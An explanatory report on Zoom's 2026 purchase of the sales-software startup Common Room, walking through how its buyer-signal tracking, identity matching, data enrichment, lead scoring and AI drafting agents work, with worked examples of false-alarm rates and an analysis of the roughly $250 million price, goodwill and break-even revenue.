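# Zoom's acquisition of Common Room

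## The deal and the two companies

Zoom, the Californian company best known for video meetings, bought the Seattle startup Common Room in July 2026. Common Room sells software for go-to-market (GTM) work, which means finding, winning and keeping customers. The software collects signs that someone may be about to buy, such as a job change or a visit to a pricing page, and combines them into a profile of the person and their employer. AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out a multi-step task) then research that person and draft a message. Zoom already had a sales product, Zoom Revenue Accelerator (ZRA), for a later part of the same work. ZRA records and analyses conversations between sellers and customers.

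Zoom (2026) announced its purchase of Common Room in a press release on 2 July. The two companies had signed a definitive agreement, a binding contract under which ownership passes once the parties meet the closing conditions. Zoom expected the deal to close "in the coming weeks" and did not disclose the financial terms. In prepared remarks for Zoom's 25 August results, Eric Yuan, the founder and chief executive, said the company had closed the acquisition "in mid-July". The only exact date in circulation, 17 July, comes from the blog of Salesmotion, another sales-software vendor. That date is consistent with Yuan's remark, but Zoom's announcement and August remarks do not confirm it.

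Many pages about the deal date from the weeks between signing and closing, so they describe it as it stood in early July. Examples include Computer Weekly's *Zoom inks deal to acquire Common Room* and a page from Fenwick, the law firm that represented Common Room, which calls the acquisition "pending".

### Common Room

Linda Lian, Viraj Mody, Tom Kleinpeter and Francis Luu founded Common Room in 2020. Lian, the chief executive, had marketed products at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, and had been an associate at Madrona Venture Group, which later invested in Common Room. Mody and Kleinpeter had held senior engineering posts at Dropbox, and Luu had spent ten years at Facebook, GeekWire reported when the sale became public.

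The idea came from a gap Lian noticed at AWS. In *Room with a View*, a January 2024 profile by Index Ventures, she recalls watching developers discuss AWS on Reddit and GitHub, then looking for them in Salesforce. Salesforce is a customer relationship management (CRM) system, which companies use to record their customers, contacts and deals. The developers were missing because nobody enters people who are neither customers nor sales leads. Index is an investor and the profile is admiring, but the problem it describes is an ordinary one, since a CRM only includes people someone has thought to record.

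Lian first planned to build a new place for such people to gather, something between a chat app and a forum. Claire Butler, a marketing director at the design-software company Figma, tried the early product for months before telling Lian the problem: Figma already had a Slack workspace, a Discord server and a customer forum, and wanted a way to see all the people scattered across them. Lian told her co-founders about the change of plan on the day they officially joined.

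Common Room began as a tool for managing online communities. *The ‘How’ Not the ‘What’* (Lian, 2021) presented it on 31 March 2021 as a "community journey platform". *Common Room, Community Management Startup Used By Confluent, Figma And Notion* (Konrad, 2021), published in Forbes, reported Lian's belief that software companies would come to find customers more through avid users and less through account managers. Pulumi, a Seattle software company, told GeekWire that it was using the pilot version to measure how engaged its community was. Lian expected product, support, marketing and customer teams to start using it after community managers, but she did not list sales teams.

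A year later, when the product went on general sale, Common Room was still calling it a "community growth platform". By January 2024 the emphasis had shifted to sales. Index Ventures described software that combined product usage, CRM records and online activity, scored people by how likely they seemed to buy, and let sales representatives add them to a series of messages in other vendors' tools. The July 2026 announcement does not use the word "community" and describes Common Room as an "AI-native" GTM intelligence platform with its own agents, RoomieAI, for research, prospecting and message writing. The technical task has changed less than the labels, since the software still has to recognise one person across many channels, as it did in 2021. But companies usually have far more money for finding people who might sign a contract than for helping community managers see who is active and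 helpful.

Judging by public records, Common Room raised no money in the five years before the sale. *How Much Did Common Room Raise?*, a page from ZoomInfo, a sales-data vendor unconnected with Zoom, lists three earlier rounds: $4.3 million and $16.3 million in 2020, and $32.3 million in 2021, in a round led by the venture firm Greylock. They total $52.9 million, which launch reports rounded to $52 million and Lian to "nearly $53M". The jobs site Welcome to the Jungle gives a total of $104.9 million, including a $52 million round in March 2022, but this almost certainly counts the same money twice. March 2022 was the month of the general launch, and GeekWire's launch coverage described the $32.3 million round as a year old and mentioned no later one. The $104.9 million figure is also exactly $52 million more than the total of the three rounds.

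Common Room still grew from fewer than 20 employees at its 2021 launch to 180 by July 2026, according to Weisend's Seattle Times story, *Zoom to buy Seattle AI startup*. The later number comes from the company's LinkedIn page, so it is approximate.

The customers that Zoom named in July were Atlassian, Anthropic, Autodesk, Notion, Okta and Snowflake. Notion had tested the pilot in 2021, and Common Room named Atlassian as a partner at the 2022 launch, along with Asana, Confluent, dbt Labs, Figma and others, so some well-known customers have stayed for years. However, the seller chose which customers to list and did not include contract sizes. All of the listed companies make software or AI models, and their users are active on GitHub, Slack and Discord. The software might collect much less data for a manufacturer or an insurer. Index Ventures writes of "thousands of GTM teams", which is not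 a count of paying companies.

Yuan told investors in August that Okta, which sells identity and login software, had expanded its Common Room contract during the May to July quarter. Okta may well have signed before Zoom owned the company. Zoom also holds shares in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Constellation Research's *Zoom’s Q2 shows strong enterprise traction, net boosted by Anthropic stake* attributes part of Zoom's unusually high profit for the same quarter to that holding. Anthropic was already using Common Room when Zoom signed the acquisition agreement, but it is now a less independent reference than the other customers.

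### Zoom in 2026

Zoom is a large, very profitable and slow-growing company. It was worth roughly $25 billion when it announced the deal and about the same in late November, based on the $85.20 share price in RTTNews' *Zoom Communications Profit Falls, But Revenues Up; Shares Down After-market* (2026) and the roughly 293 million shares outstanding over the summer. Zoom (2026) reported revenue of $1.277 billion for the three months to 31 July, up 4.9% on a year earlier, and held $7.2 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of the period. Revenue for the following quarter was $1.290 billion, again up 4.9%. Zoom now expects revenue of between $5.100 billion and $5.105 billion for the fiscal year that ends in January 2027, which would be its first year above $5 billion.

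Zoom's overall growth rate combines a nearly flat online business with a faster-growing enterprise business. Online customers, who subscribe on the website, brought in $489.7 million in the quarter to July, up 0.6% from a year before. Enterprise customers, whom Zoom reaches through its sales force, resellers and partners, brought in $787.5 million, up 7.8%. Enterprise growth then rose to 8.6% in the autumn quarter, the fastest in thirteen quarters according to Telecompaper's *Zoom sales growth remains on stable 5% trajectory in Q3*.

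Zoom's revenue from existing Enterprise customers was weaker. The company tracks how much a fixed group of these customers pays compared with a year earlier, measured in annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscriptions in force on a given date. In July the figure, averaged over twelve months, was 99%. Existing customers as a group were paying slightly less than before, including the effect of cancellations, so the growth had to come from customers new to the Enterprise group. This gives Zoom an obvious interest in having more to sell to existing customers.

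Zoom has been adding products for years. Its *Fiscal 2026 Annual Report* lists meetings, team chat, documents, a business telephone service with more than 10 million seats, software for customer-service call centres, an events product and Workvivo, an internal communications service whose annual recurring revenue has since passed $100 million. An assistant called AI Companion works across most of them. Zoom calls the whole a "system of action", meaning software that records a conversation and also carries out the work that follows from it.

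### How a business sale runs

Selling software to another company can take weeks or months from the first sign of interest to the contract, and it involves several people on each side. Suppose an engineer at a retail chain begins reading a security software firm's technical guides and asks a question in its public forum. A few days later, someone at the same chain opens the firm's pricing page.

Each of these is a buying signal, an event that sellers take as a sign that someone may buy. The page visits are also first-party data, which the firm collects itself, like its CRM records and product usage logs. If enough signals point to the retail chain, the sales team will treat it as an in-market account, a company that is probably looking for this kind of product. The team may be wrong, because the engineer could be a student on a placement or could be writing a comparison for a blog. Signal-tracking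 software such as Common Room is used at this first stage.

The team then needs the name, job title and email address of someone to approach, which a forum name and a company's web traffic do not provide. Adding these details from outside sources is called enrichment, and sales teams often buy the data from several vendors because each has gaps in its coverage. A sales representative then enters the contact in a sequence, a timed series of emails and calls run in a sales-engagement tool such as Outreach.

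If the engineer replies, the next steps are a first call to learn what the retailer needs, a demonstration, and then meetings with the people who control the budget and those who must approve the security and legal terms. These conversations take place over video and telephone, where Zoom has always operated. Conversation-intelligence software records them and picks out important details, such as an objection to the price or the name of a competitor.

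The seller tracks this whole process in its CRM. The representative enters the deal with an expected value and closing date, moves it from stage to stage, and marks it won when the retailer signs. Managers add up the open deals to forecast the quarter's sales. After the sale, a customer-success team takes over and tries to secure the renewal. The seller also starts watching for signals again, since a customer whose usage is climbing may be ready to buy more.

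### Zoom Revenue Accelerator before the deal

ZRA covered the middle and later stages. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Zoom described it as conversation-intelligence software for Zoom Meetings and Zoom Phone that reconciles the analysis of calls with CRM data. This matters because representatives type in CRM entries and can get them wrong. For example, a representative may have marked a deal as likely to close this month even though the customer said on the last call that the budget would not be settled until spring. A manager who can compare the call with the record can see the conflict, correct the forecast and talk to the representative about how the call went.

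By July Zoom was using a grander name, "revenue orchestration platform", for a product that offered coaching, sales forecasts and information on the status of each deal. The product had a respectable but not dominant position in the market. The research firm Forrester rated it "Strong" when it first appeared in Forrester's comparison of conversation-intelligence products. Yuan said in August that the number of paying customers had grown 41% in a year, but he did not give the number, so the growth rate does not show how large the business was.

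On 22 July, just after the closing, Zoom (2026) announced the general availability of three ZRA features that are easy to mistake for products of the acquisition: Sales Assist, which prompts a seller during a live call; Ask ZRA, which answers questions about past conversations and revenue data; and Sales Roleplay, which lets sellers practise on simulated customers. Zoom presented all three as additions to ZRA's existing conversation analysis, coaching and forecasting, and did not mention Common Room.

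Before July, ZRA had no information about people who had not yet spoken to a seller. It relied on recorded conversations, so in the retail chain example it would have had nothing to work with until the engineer agreed to a call.

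## How Common Room finds likely buyers

Common Room's software is used before that first call. It collects buying signals, works out who produced them, fills in missing details about those people and ranks them before drafting a message. Zoom and Common Room call the resulting profile of a person and their employer "buyer intelligence". Each step uses the output of the one before, so an early mistake can end up in an email.

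In this fictional example, the engineer at the retail chain is named Ruth Calder, and her employer is Marlow Stores. The security software firm whose guides she is reading is the Common Room customer.

### Collecting signals

The firm starts by pasting a short piece of tracking code into its website. According to Common Room's *Set Up Website Visitor Tracking*, the code sets a cookie, a small file in the visitor's browser that links their page visits. The cookie lasts a year and renews on every visit. The code also captures the visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

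The IP address often identifies a visitor's employer but not the visitor. Common Room's *Known vs Anonymous Website Visits* calls visitors "anonymous" if the software has found only their company or location from the IP address, and "known" if it can name them, usually because they filled in a form, logged in or clicked a tagged link. If the software finds neither a person nor a company, it hides the visit but keeps the data.

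Calder reads two guides at the office on Monday, and the firm sees only that someone at Marlow Stores is interested. On Wednesday she opens the pricing page. On Friday she downloads a case study and enters her work email address in a form. Common Room can now identify her, and it links Monday's and Wednesday's visits to her because the cookie shows they came from the same browser. A CRM would normally record only the form submission.

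The firm can name a larger share of its visitors by adding each recipient's email address to the links in its marketing emails. Common Room puts the gain at over 50% but doesn't give a starting point. The link identifies the email's recipient, who may not be the person who clicked. If Calder forwards the email to a colleague, the software will presumably record the colleague's visit as Calder's, making her look more interested than she is.

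Customers can also turn on a service from a partner, Vector, that tries to identify anonymous US visitors by name. It is up to customers to check whether this is legal. Common Room's *Enhanced US Visitor Tracking* says "Tests show 60–75% accuracy" but does not describe the tests or define accuracy. If accuracy means the share of names that are correct, 25–40% of the names are wrong.

Common Room also uses many sources besides the website. Its documentation index lists connections to CRMs, product-usage databases, Slack, Discord, GitHub, LinkedIn and Reddit, and the software monitors job changes, job adverts and company news. Customers can import data from Bombora, 6sense and G2 on which companies seem to be researching a product. That data does not identify individual people, so Common Room uses its own data to suggest whom to approach.

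An administrator at the security firm chooses which sources to connect, and signals then arrive without anyone approving them. None of these signals proves that Calder wants to buy. Common Room separates people's own actions from what others do to them, such as replying to their posts, because it considers the former better evidence of intent. This removes some noise, but people may also act out of curiosity, with no plan to buy.

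### Working out who is who

By Friday the firm has Calder's form, a forum question from "rcalder" and a GitHub account with a photograph but no surname. Identity resolution means deciding which of these belong to the same person. An exact match relies on a shared identifier. If the forum account uses the email address she typed into the form, both are almost certainly hers. A probable match combines weaker evidence, such as a similar name, the same employer or the same network address. Exact matching tends to miss connections. It can treat one person with work and personal email addresses as two people, according to Amperity, a customer-data software vendor. Probable matching finds more connections but risks joining two people whose details are similar.

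Common Room's identity engine, Person360, uses both sorts of evidence. It compares email addresses, social-media handles, profile pictures, behaviour and company connections, according to Common Room's *No Assembly Required* (2025). It merges profiles automatically only when it has "100% confidence" in the match. Otherwise it proposes the merge, highlights any conflicting details and waits for a user to click yes or no, according to Common Room's *Merge Contacts*. However, the 100% is a model's estimate, and the model can give that score to a false match if its data is wrong.

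Common Room's example of a bad match involves two colleagues, Josh L. and Josh G. A data vendor guesses an email address from a name and an employer, and assigns Josh L.'s address to Josh G. Every later lookup starts from that address, so the seller ends up with Josh L.'s details under Josh G.'s name. Common Room attributes this mistake to conventional enrichment tools, but it also gets data from outside suppliers and depends on its quality checks to catch the same mistake.

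If this happened at Marlow Stores, where Ryan Calder manages the warehouses, the merged profile might show Ryan's job title above Ruth's reading history. A sales rep who opened it could spot the mistake if it listed two email addresses or two career histories, or if it showed a warehouse manager giving opinions about access tokens. Users can merge any two profiles themselves, but they have to ask Common Room's support team to undo a merge.

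The software can also fail to connect two of Ruth's profiles. Each profile will then understate her interest, or two reps will write to her in the same week.

### Filling in the details

Common Room now has Calder's email address but not her job title or phone number. For these it uses enrichment data from "dozens of providers", according to Common Room's *Person360™*. The usual method, called a waterfall, is to ask one provider, then a second if the first has no answer, and so on. Common Room also gives a confidence score to every provider and every field they return, and blocks the answers it considers unreliable.

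The company says it calculates these scores with Bayesian probability, a method for updating an estimate as evidence comes in. For example, suppose Calder's title is either "security engineer" or "head of security", with even odds at the start, and each supplier is right 80% of the time. If one supplier answers "security engineer", that title becomes 80% likely. If a second, independent supplier agrees, the probability rises to 94%, which is 0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²).

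The second supplier's answer should raise the figure only if the two suppliers are independent. If both copied the same old LinkedIn profile, the figure should stay at 80%. This is a realistic worry, since Common Room blames wrong profiles mainly on people who have not updated their public pages and on data partners who have not caught up with recent changes. The company says its model accounts for how fresh and reliable each source is, but does not say whether it corrects for suppliers that copy from the same place.

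Most enrichment needs no decision from the customer. Nobody approves each new job title, for example, although users can correct a profile by hand. Phone numbers are an exception because the administrator chooses whether Common Room looks them up automatically or on request.

Common Room sells a tool called DataAgent for dealing with stale records already in the CRM. It compares the customer's Salesforce records with Common Room's own data and lists probable duplicates and contacts who seem to have changed jobs. An administrator first reviews the settings, then selects the records to fix. A flag means only that the two systems disagree, and the Salesforce record may be correct, since a rep can hear about a promotion before any data supplier does. It is also unclear whether DataAgent corrects the Salesforce records itself. Common Room's *How to Use DataAgent* first describes a clean-up that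 changes them directly, but later states that customers must make the corrections themselves, using an exported list.

### Scoring

The customer has most control over the ranking. Common Room's *Scores Guide* describes a system in which an administrator writes two sets of rules. Fit rules cover attributes of a person or company, such as job title or number of employees, while behaviour rules cover what they have done. Each value gets between −10 and +10 points, and the administrator decides how much weight to give fit relative to behaviour.

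Say the security firm gives Calder 8 points for a title containing "security" and 6 for the size of Marlow Stores, for a fit score of 14. She gets 9 for visiting the pricing page and 6 for downloading the case study, for a behaviour score of 15. If fit is weighted at 40% and behaviour at 60%, her total is 14.6. Common Room then converts the total into a percentile by comparing it with the totals of the firm's other contacts. If Calder is in the 93rd percentile, she has outscored about 93% of the firm's contacts.

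The 93rd percentile is a rank, not a 93% chance of a sale. Somebody will be at the top of the list even in a month when nobody is buying. The weights are also the administrator's opinions until the firm has compared them with the deals it later won. The profile shows the main factors behind a score, so a rep can see whether Calder ranks highly because of three visits to the pricing page or because of a job title that looks doubtful.

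Common Room also advertises an agent, RoomieAI Orchestrate, that "does scoring and prioritization for you". The product page does not explain how the agent's choices relate to the administrator's rules. The rules show a customer more clearly why one account ranked above another.

### From a score to a draft email

Calder's score puts her in a segment, a saved list that updates itself as people meet its conditions. The security firm defined this one as security staff at large retailers who have looked at prices. When she joins it, an agent called RoomieAI Spark sends the responsible rep a message in Slack or by email summarizing who she is, why she matters and what to do next. An administrator chooses which segments trigger alerts. Common Room's *RoomieAI Spark* recommends starting with one or two so that reps don't get too many alerts.

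A second agent, RoomieAI Capture, researches her employer. The administrator tells it which companies and topics to cover and what form the answer should take, and it searches the public web and the firm's own data. A third, RoomieAI Activate, writes the message using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant records and gives them to a language model along with the instructions. The sample template in Common Room's *Automate account research with agentic AI* has slots for the target company's hiring trends, risks, main competitors and latest earnings call.

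The draft to Calder might mention that Marlow Stores is advertising for two cloud security engineers, refer to the guide she read on Monday and suggest a short call. The rep deletes the reference to Monday, which would show Calder that the firm has been watching her, and adds the email to a sequence in Outreach.

That rep is the last person to check a message before it is sent, and customers can remove this step. Common Room's *RoomieAI™ Message Snippets* advises reps to review every draft, because the model is more likely to make things up when a message needs a deep understanding of the product or of the relationship with the recipient. Yet Common Room's *Scale personalized outbound with AI* ends by showing customers how to put the process "on autopilot", using a workflow that adds everyone in a segment to an email sequence and generates a message for each person. The instructions don't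 include a review step. One reviewer on Amazon's AWS Marketplace complained that the generated text still needed too much manual work.

A default setting makes automatic outreach riskier. According to Common Room's *Workflows Overview*, a new workflow that runs on a set of contacts includes everyone who already meets its conditions, unless the user ticks a box to limit it to people who meet them later. A firm that sets up a workflow to greet new prospects could therefore message every existing contact who qualifies. The workflow keeps a log for each contact, which helps show afterwards who was affected.

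Now suppose the software had merged Ruth with Ryan. The agent would receive Ryan's job title, Ruth's visits and a true fact about Marlow's hiring, and would write a polished email to a warehouse manager about a security guide he has never opened. The language model would have written accurately from a false record, so a rep who read only the draft would find nothing wrong. To catch the mistake, the rep would have to open the profile and check whether one person could plausibly have done everything in it. Otherwise the first sign of the mistake would be a bounced email or a puzzled reply.

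In Common Room's *The Case for Continuous CRM Data Integrity in AI GTM* (2026), the sales-operations consultant Jacki Leahy describes emails that mention a company the recipient left months ago, prospects who get several LinkedIn messages because their duplicate records did not merge, and junior salespeople whom AI ranks as important because their titles sound senior. The article promotes DataAgent, so Common Room has a reason to make the problem sound serious. But it makes a fair point that a person who notices an odd title will often skip the record, whereas an automated workflow will send the email.

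### How many flagged accounts are false alarms

Even with perfect records, most of the accounts flagged by the signals may not be buying anything. Few companies are in the market for a given product at any one time, so a small error rate among the rest produces many false alarms.

In a hypothetical market of 10,000 accounts, 200 are looking to buy. The signals flag 120 of those 200 (60%) and 490 of the other 9,800 (5%).

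| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-market | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Not in-market | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 610 | 9,390 | 10,000 |

Of the 610 flagged accounts, 120 (about 20%) are real prospects, compared with 2% of accounts picked at random. The signals therefore make a rep about ten times as likely to contact a real prospect, but about four in five of the flagged accounts are still wrong. A vendor's claim of a tenfold improvement can therefore be true even when its customers' sales teams complain that most of the leads are bad.

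Which of the two matters more depends on how much effort each contact takes. If a rep spends an hour preparing each call, a tenfold gain is very valuable, and the rep will soon find out which accounts have no interest. An automated email takes almost no effort to send. It mainly burdens the 490 companies that did not want it, and it harms the sender gradually, as people stop reading its emails or mark them as spam.

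The example also suggests that reducing false alarms would help more than catching more in-market accounts. If better signals caught 90% of in-market accounts instead of 60%, the share of real prospects among flagged accounts would rise only from 20% to 27%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 2% would raise that share to 38%. The share would fall if purchases were rarer. With 50 in-market accounts instead of 200, fewer than 6% of flagged accounts would be real prospects.

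Users often deal with this by requiring several signals at once, which they call stacking. Suppose the firm acts only when two independent signals agree, each with the same error rates as before. It would flag about 97 accounts, of which 72, or roughly three-quarters, would be real buyers, but it would miss the other 128 of the 200 buyers. In practice the gain would be smaller, because signals are rarely independent. For example, a student comparing security products for an essay will read the guides and open the pricing page too.

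Misidentifying people would further reduce the number of useful messages. If the firm relied on Vector's names and 60% to 75% were right, it would reach the right person at only 72 to 90 of the 120 real prospects. Between 12% and 15% of its messages would go to the right person at a company that wanted to buy.

### Evidence from the company and its users

Common Room publishes several figures about its accuracy, but they are hard to interpret. It claims match rates 30% to 50% higher than a lookup with a single vendor. A match rate normally measures how often a search returns a result, whether or not the result is correct, and a service that queries dozens of vendors should return results more often than a single vendor. The figure comes from "bakeoffs", or head-to-head trials, but the company doesn't say how many records they covered or who judged the results.

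Another claim in the article is that better merging reduces duplicate records by as much as 79%. Later in the article, 79% is instead the improvement in automatic merging, which is a different measure. If the old software merged 300 of 1,000 duplicates, a 79% improvement would raise that to 537. The number of duplicates left would fall from 700 to 463, a reduction of about a third. In both versions, "as much as" means 79% is the best case.

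The customer stories have similar problems. Notion's reps booked 30% more meetings a month, and Semgrep, which sells code-security tools, increased its pipeline (the value of its open deals) by 74% in a quarter. Common Room chose both examples, and its summaries mention no comparison group, so a new product or a larger sales team could account for part of the increases. The result from the software company incident.io is more concrete, with duplicate accounts falling from about 3% to about 0.3%. That is a 90% reduction, but the headline credits DataAgent with a 70% reduction.

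User reviews come from outside the company, but they can't replace a test. AWS Marketplace shows 105 reviews from another site, and the ten on its first page are mostly positive. One salesperson considers any contact the software names worth pursuing. Two others find the contact details weak, and one of them needs a second supplier for phone numbers. A user whose CRM did not fit Common Room's database says setup took about six months and problems remain. One reviewer praises the research agent for listing its sources, which lets a rep check its findings.

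Zoom evidently also thinks Common Room needs to be more reliable. In a job advert due to close in September 2026, it sought a senior product manager to make Common Room's data fresher and more accurate and to strengthen its connections with other systems "so customers trust us and expand".

None of these sources gives the share of flagged accounts that are really in-market, which the worked example depends on. A customer can measure it by mixing a random sample of unflagged accounts in with the flagged ones, having reps contact them all without knowing which is which, and counting how many in each group lead to a serious sales conversation. The sample has to be fairly large, since in the example 500 unflagged accounts would contain only about four buyers. To test the messages, the customer can send AI drafts to a randomly chosen half of a list and emails written by its reps to the other half,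 then compare the meetings booked and the complaints received.

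## What Zoom paid and what the purchase must earn

Zoom paid about $250 million for Common Room. The July announcement didn't include the price, which became public on 25 August, when Zoom reported its results for the quarter to 31 July. Michelle Chang, the finance chief, told analysts on the results call that Common Room was Zoom's largest acquisition to date, at $250 million, according to the *Q2 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The cash-flow statement in the results lists $248.7 million as "cash paid for acquisition, net of cash acquired", without naming the company.

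The price may not have been known from the start. *Zoom to Acquire Common Room for $250 Million in Its Largest-Ever Deal* (Mitchell, 2026) is dated 2 July and gives the price, but the site updated the article on 31 August, six days after the call.

Zoom could withhold the price for nearly eight weeks because US rules require a prompt filing about an acquisition only when it is large relative to the buyer. The $250 million price was about 2% of Zoom's total assets in January. On 10 July, the newest Zoom filing listed by Equibles, a site that tracks company filings, was from 15 June, before the deal.

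### Why the two figures differ

"Net of cash acquired" means that Zoom subtracted the cash Common Room held at the time of the takeover. If Zoom had paid the sellers $254 million and Common Room had held $5.3 million, the statement would show $248.7 million. Chang's $250 million is also a round number. The cash line can also leave out part of a purchase price, for instance if the buyer holds back money in case of later claims against the sellers, or gives staff its own shares in exchange for their old stock options.

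The $1.3 million gap is too small to matter, but retention pay could matter. Buyers of startups often promise founders and engineers extra money if they stay for a few years, and accountants treat this as wages, not as part of the purchase price. If Zoom promised $30 million in retention pay, the deal would cost about $280 million in total.

Zoom includes retention payments in a line called acquisition-related expenses, along with deal costs and the gradual write-down of acquired software. The line came to $9.3 million in the quarter to July, up from $9.1 million the quarter before, when Zoom did not yet own Common Room, so little of it can be new. But Zoom had owned the company for only about two weeks by the end of July, and retention pay usually builds up over years.

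### What the goodwill shows

Accountants record a purchase by valuing the assets they can identify separately, such as software, customer contracts and cash, and subtracting the liabilities. The rest of the price is goodwill. Zoom's goodwill rose by $198.8 million, from $400.4 million on 31 January to $599.2 million on 31 July. Nearly all of the increase probably comes from Common Room, because Zoom paid cash for no other company in those six months. Exchange rates and late corrections to earlier purchases can also change the total slightly.

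Goodwill therefore makes up roughly 80% of the price, which leaves about $50 million for identifiable assets, net of liabilities. The technology and customer contracts may be worth somewhat more than that, since Common Room will have had liabilities such as prepaid subscriptions. Accounting rules don't count a skilled workforce as a separate asset, so the goodwill includes the value of Common Room's 180 or so employees. It also includes whatever Zoom hopes to gain by selling the software alongside its own. On these figures, Zoom paid mainly for people and for business that Common Room had yet to win.

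The notes to Zoom's quarterly reports to the US securities regulator (Form 10-Q) should give the exact split between goodwill, technology and customer contracts, and any retention pay. The July report should have the first estimate and the October report any revision. A large sum for customer contracts would suggest that Common Room had more revenue than Chang's remarks imply.

Zoom's accounts may never show whether the purchase failed. Companies test goodwill by business unit, not by purchase, and write it down only if the whole unit is worth less than its book value. If Zoom treats itself as a single unit, the test would compare its market value of about $25 billion with its book equity of $11.3 billion, so Common Room could lose every customer without causing a goodwill write-down.

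### How large the purchase was for Zoom

The table compares the $248.7 million in cash with other amounts from the same period. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates after paying for its equipment and buildings.

| | Amount | Common Room's price as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow, quarter to July | $472.4 million | 53% |
| Share buybacks, same quarter | $352 million | 71% |
| Minority stakes and similar investments, same quarter | $295.4 million | 84% |
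| Cash and marketable securities, 31 July | $7.2 billion | 3.4% |
| Zoom's market value, early July | $25.4 billion | 1.0% |

The buyback figure comes from the prepared remarks Zoom published with its August results. The cash-flow statement has a slightly higher figure, $360.5 million, which includes a tax on buybacks. In November Zoom also announced its first quarterly dividend, of $0.25 a share, according to Sci-Tech Today's *Zoom Communications Q3 FY2027 Earnings*. Zoom has about 290 million shares outstanding, so the dividend will cost about $290 million a year, more than it paid for Common Room.

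Investors therefore have little reason to worry that the purchase strained Zoom's finances. Zoom could lose all $250 million and still have about $7 billion in cash and securities. The risks are that the money earns less than it would have elsewhere and that managers spend time on a business too small to change Zoom's growth.

Common Room was still Zoom's largest acquisition, if Chang is right. Workvivo, which Zoom bought in 2023, and BrightHire, a recruiting software company it bought more recently, would then each have cost less than $250 million. BrightHire reportedly cost $98 million, which would make Common Room about two and a half times as expensive. The $98 million figure needs checking against the annual report that Zoom (2026) filed in February.

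### Why there is no revenue multiple

Investors often compare software purchases by dividing the price by the acquired company's yearly revenue. Neither Zoom nor Common Room has published Common Room's revenue, so outsiders can't calculate this ratio. If Common Room's revenue were $10 million a year, Zoom would have paid 25 times revenue, which makes sense only if sales grow very fast for years. If it were $50 million, Zoom would have paid 5 times revenue, and much slower growth could justify the deal.

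Chang's comments narrow the range only slightly. She called Common Room an early-stage company whose effect on Zoom's $5 billion in revenue would be "de minimis", or too small to matter. But a finance chief could reasonably say the same of $50 million, which is 1% of Zoom's revenue.

Later on the same call, Allan Verkhovski of the brokerage BTIG asked whether it was fair to assume that Common Room accounted for about $10 million or less of Zoom's revenue forecast for the year. Chang said Zoom would not quantify it. The forecast would include Common Room's revenue only for the six and a half months from the closing to the end of January. Revenue of $10 million over that period is about $18 million a year, which would put the price at about 14 times annual revenue. A lower figure would make the multiple higher. Either way, the multiple rests on a guess that Chang neither confirmed nor rejected.

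Zoom paid about 4.7 times the $52.9 million Common Room had raised from investors, and roughly $1.4 million per employee, but these ratios are of little use in judging Common Room's value.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose Zoom's shareholders want a return of 10% a year on a risky purchase. To return that on $250 million, Common Room must earn $25 million a year after tax, whatever it earns now. That is about $32 million before tax at the US federal corporate rate of 21%.

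The revenue needed for this depends on the operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs. Common Room would have to bring in about $79 million a year at a 40% margin, or $158 million at 20%.

Requiring a 10% return is a choice, and Zoom had safer uses for the money. It could have left the $250 million in its securities portfolio. Zoom's "other income", presumably mostly interest, came to $66.4 million in the quarter, or about 3.7% a year on its cash and securities. It could also have bought back more of its own shares, which cost about $95 each during the quarter. Zoom forecast adjusted earnings of about $6.10 a share for the year, a 6.4% return on that price.

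| Return to match | Profit needed before tax | Revenue at a 40% margin | Revenue at a 20% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest, 3.7% before tax | $9 million | $23 million | $46 million |
| Share buybacks, 6.4% after tax | $20 million | $51 million | $101 million |
| Target of 10% after tax | $32 million | $79 million | $158 million |

The margin is the weakest assumption. Zoom's adjusted margin was 40.0% in the quarter to July, but that excludes share-based pay and acquisition-related expenses. Under standard accounting rules the margin was 24.6%, and at that level meeting the 10% target would take about $129 million of revenue. Chang also told analysts that businesses like Common Room have lower margins than Zoom, and that Zoom would work to close the gap as they grew.

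Common Room may well be losing money. Neither company publishes its payroll, but if we assume that each of Common Room's 180 employees costs $200,000 a year, its payroll would be $36 million a year. With $18 million of revenue, it would lose $18 million a year even before paying for computing and contact data.

Zoom's August forecast was consistent with Common Room adding some revenue but no profit. The company raised its revenue forecast for the year but left its forecast for adjusted operating income at $2.065 billion to $2.075 billion, and Chang said Common Room was part of the reason. Any reduction in profit from the purchase was small enough for the rest of the company to offset. In November Zoom also raised its operating income forecast, to between $2.095 billion and $2.100 billion, RTTNews reported.

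A delay in profits would raise the revenue Common Room needs. If it earns nothing for three years, shareholders who want 10% a year will need that return on $333 million, which is the original $250 million plus the returns they missed. Common Room would then need about $105 million of revenue at a 40% margin, or $211 million at 20%. Profit growth after that point would lower the requirement. If profits were expected to rise by 3% a year indefinitely, a buyer who wants 10% overall would need a first-year return of only 7%. With no delay, that would reduce the revenue needed to about $55 million at the higher margin and $111 million at the lower one.

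The revenue in this calculation includes Common Room subscriptions and any ZRA sales that Zoom makes only because it can now offer both products. Zoom can probably estimate those extra ZRA sales from its records, but outsiders will find that hard, especially if Zoom sells the two products for one price.

### Workvivo as a yardstick

Workvivo is a rough guide to how quickly a Zoom acquisition can grow. Yuan said in August that Workvivo's ARR had passed $100 million, about three years after the purchase. If Common Room reached that level as quickly, it would meet the simple 10% target at a 40% margin but fall well short at 20%. If it earned nothing before then, it would fall just short even at 40%.

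The comparison favors Common Room in one respect. A growing company that has just reached $100 million in ARR will have collected less than that over the previous twelve months, because some of its subscriptions are new.

Zoom also did not say in its August remarks what Workvivo's ARR was when it bought the company. Growth from $10 million to $100 million would be a much better record than growth from $50 million, and only the growth since the purchase helps predict what Zoom might do with Common Room. Yuan said on the call that Workvivo's new customers "quite often" had not been Zoom customers before. He presented this as a sign of how much Zoom could still sell to its existing customers. It also makes Workvivo's growth weak evidence that Zoom can sell an acquired product to companies that already use its meetings or phones.

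### Why Zoom's results cannot yet measure the deal

Zoom has reported two quarters since it bought Common Room, and both contain striking numbers that have little to do with it.

| | Quarter to July 2026 | Quarter to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,277.2 million | $1,290.6 million |
| Operating income | $314.3 million | $317.7 million |
| Gains on strategic investments | $1,614.2 million | $10.2 million |
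| Net income | $1,542.4 million | $312.4 million |
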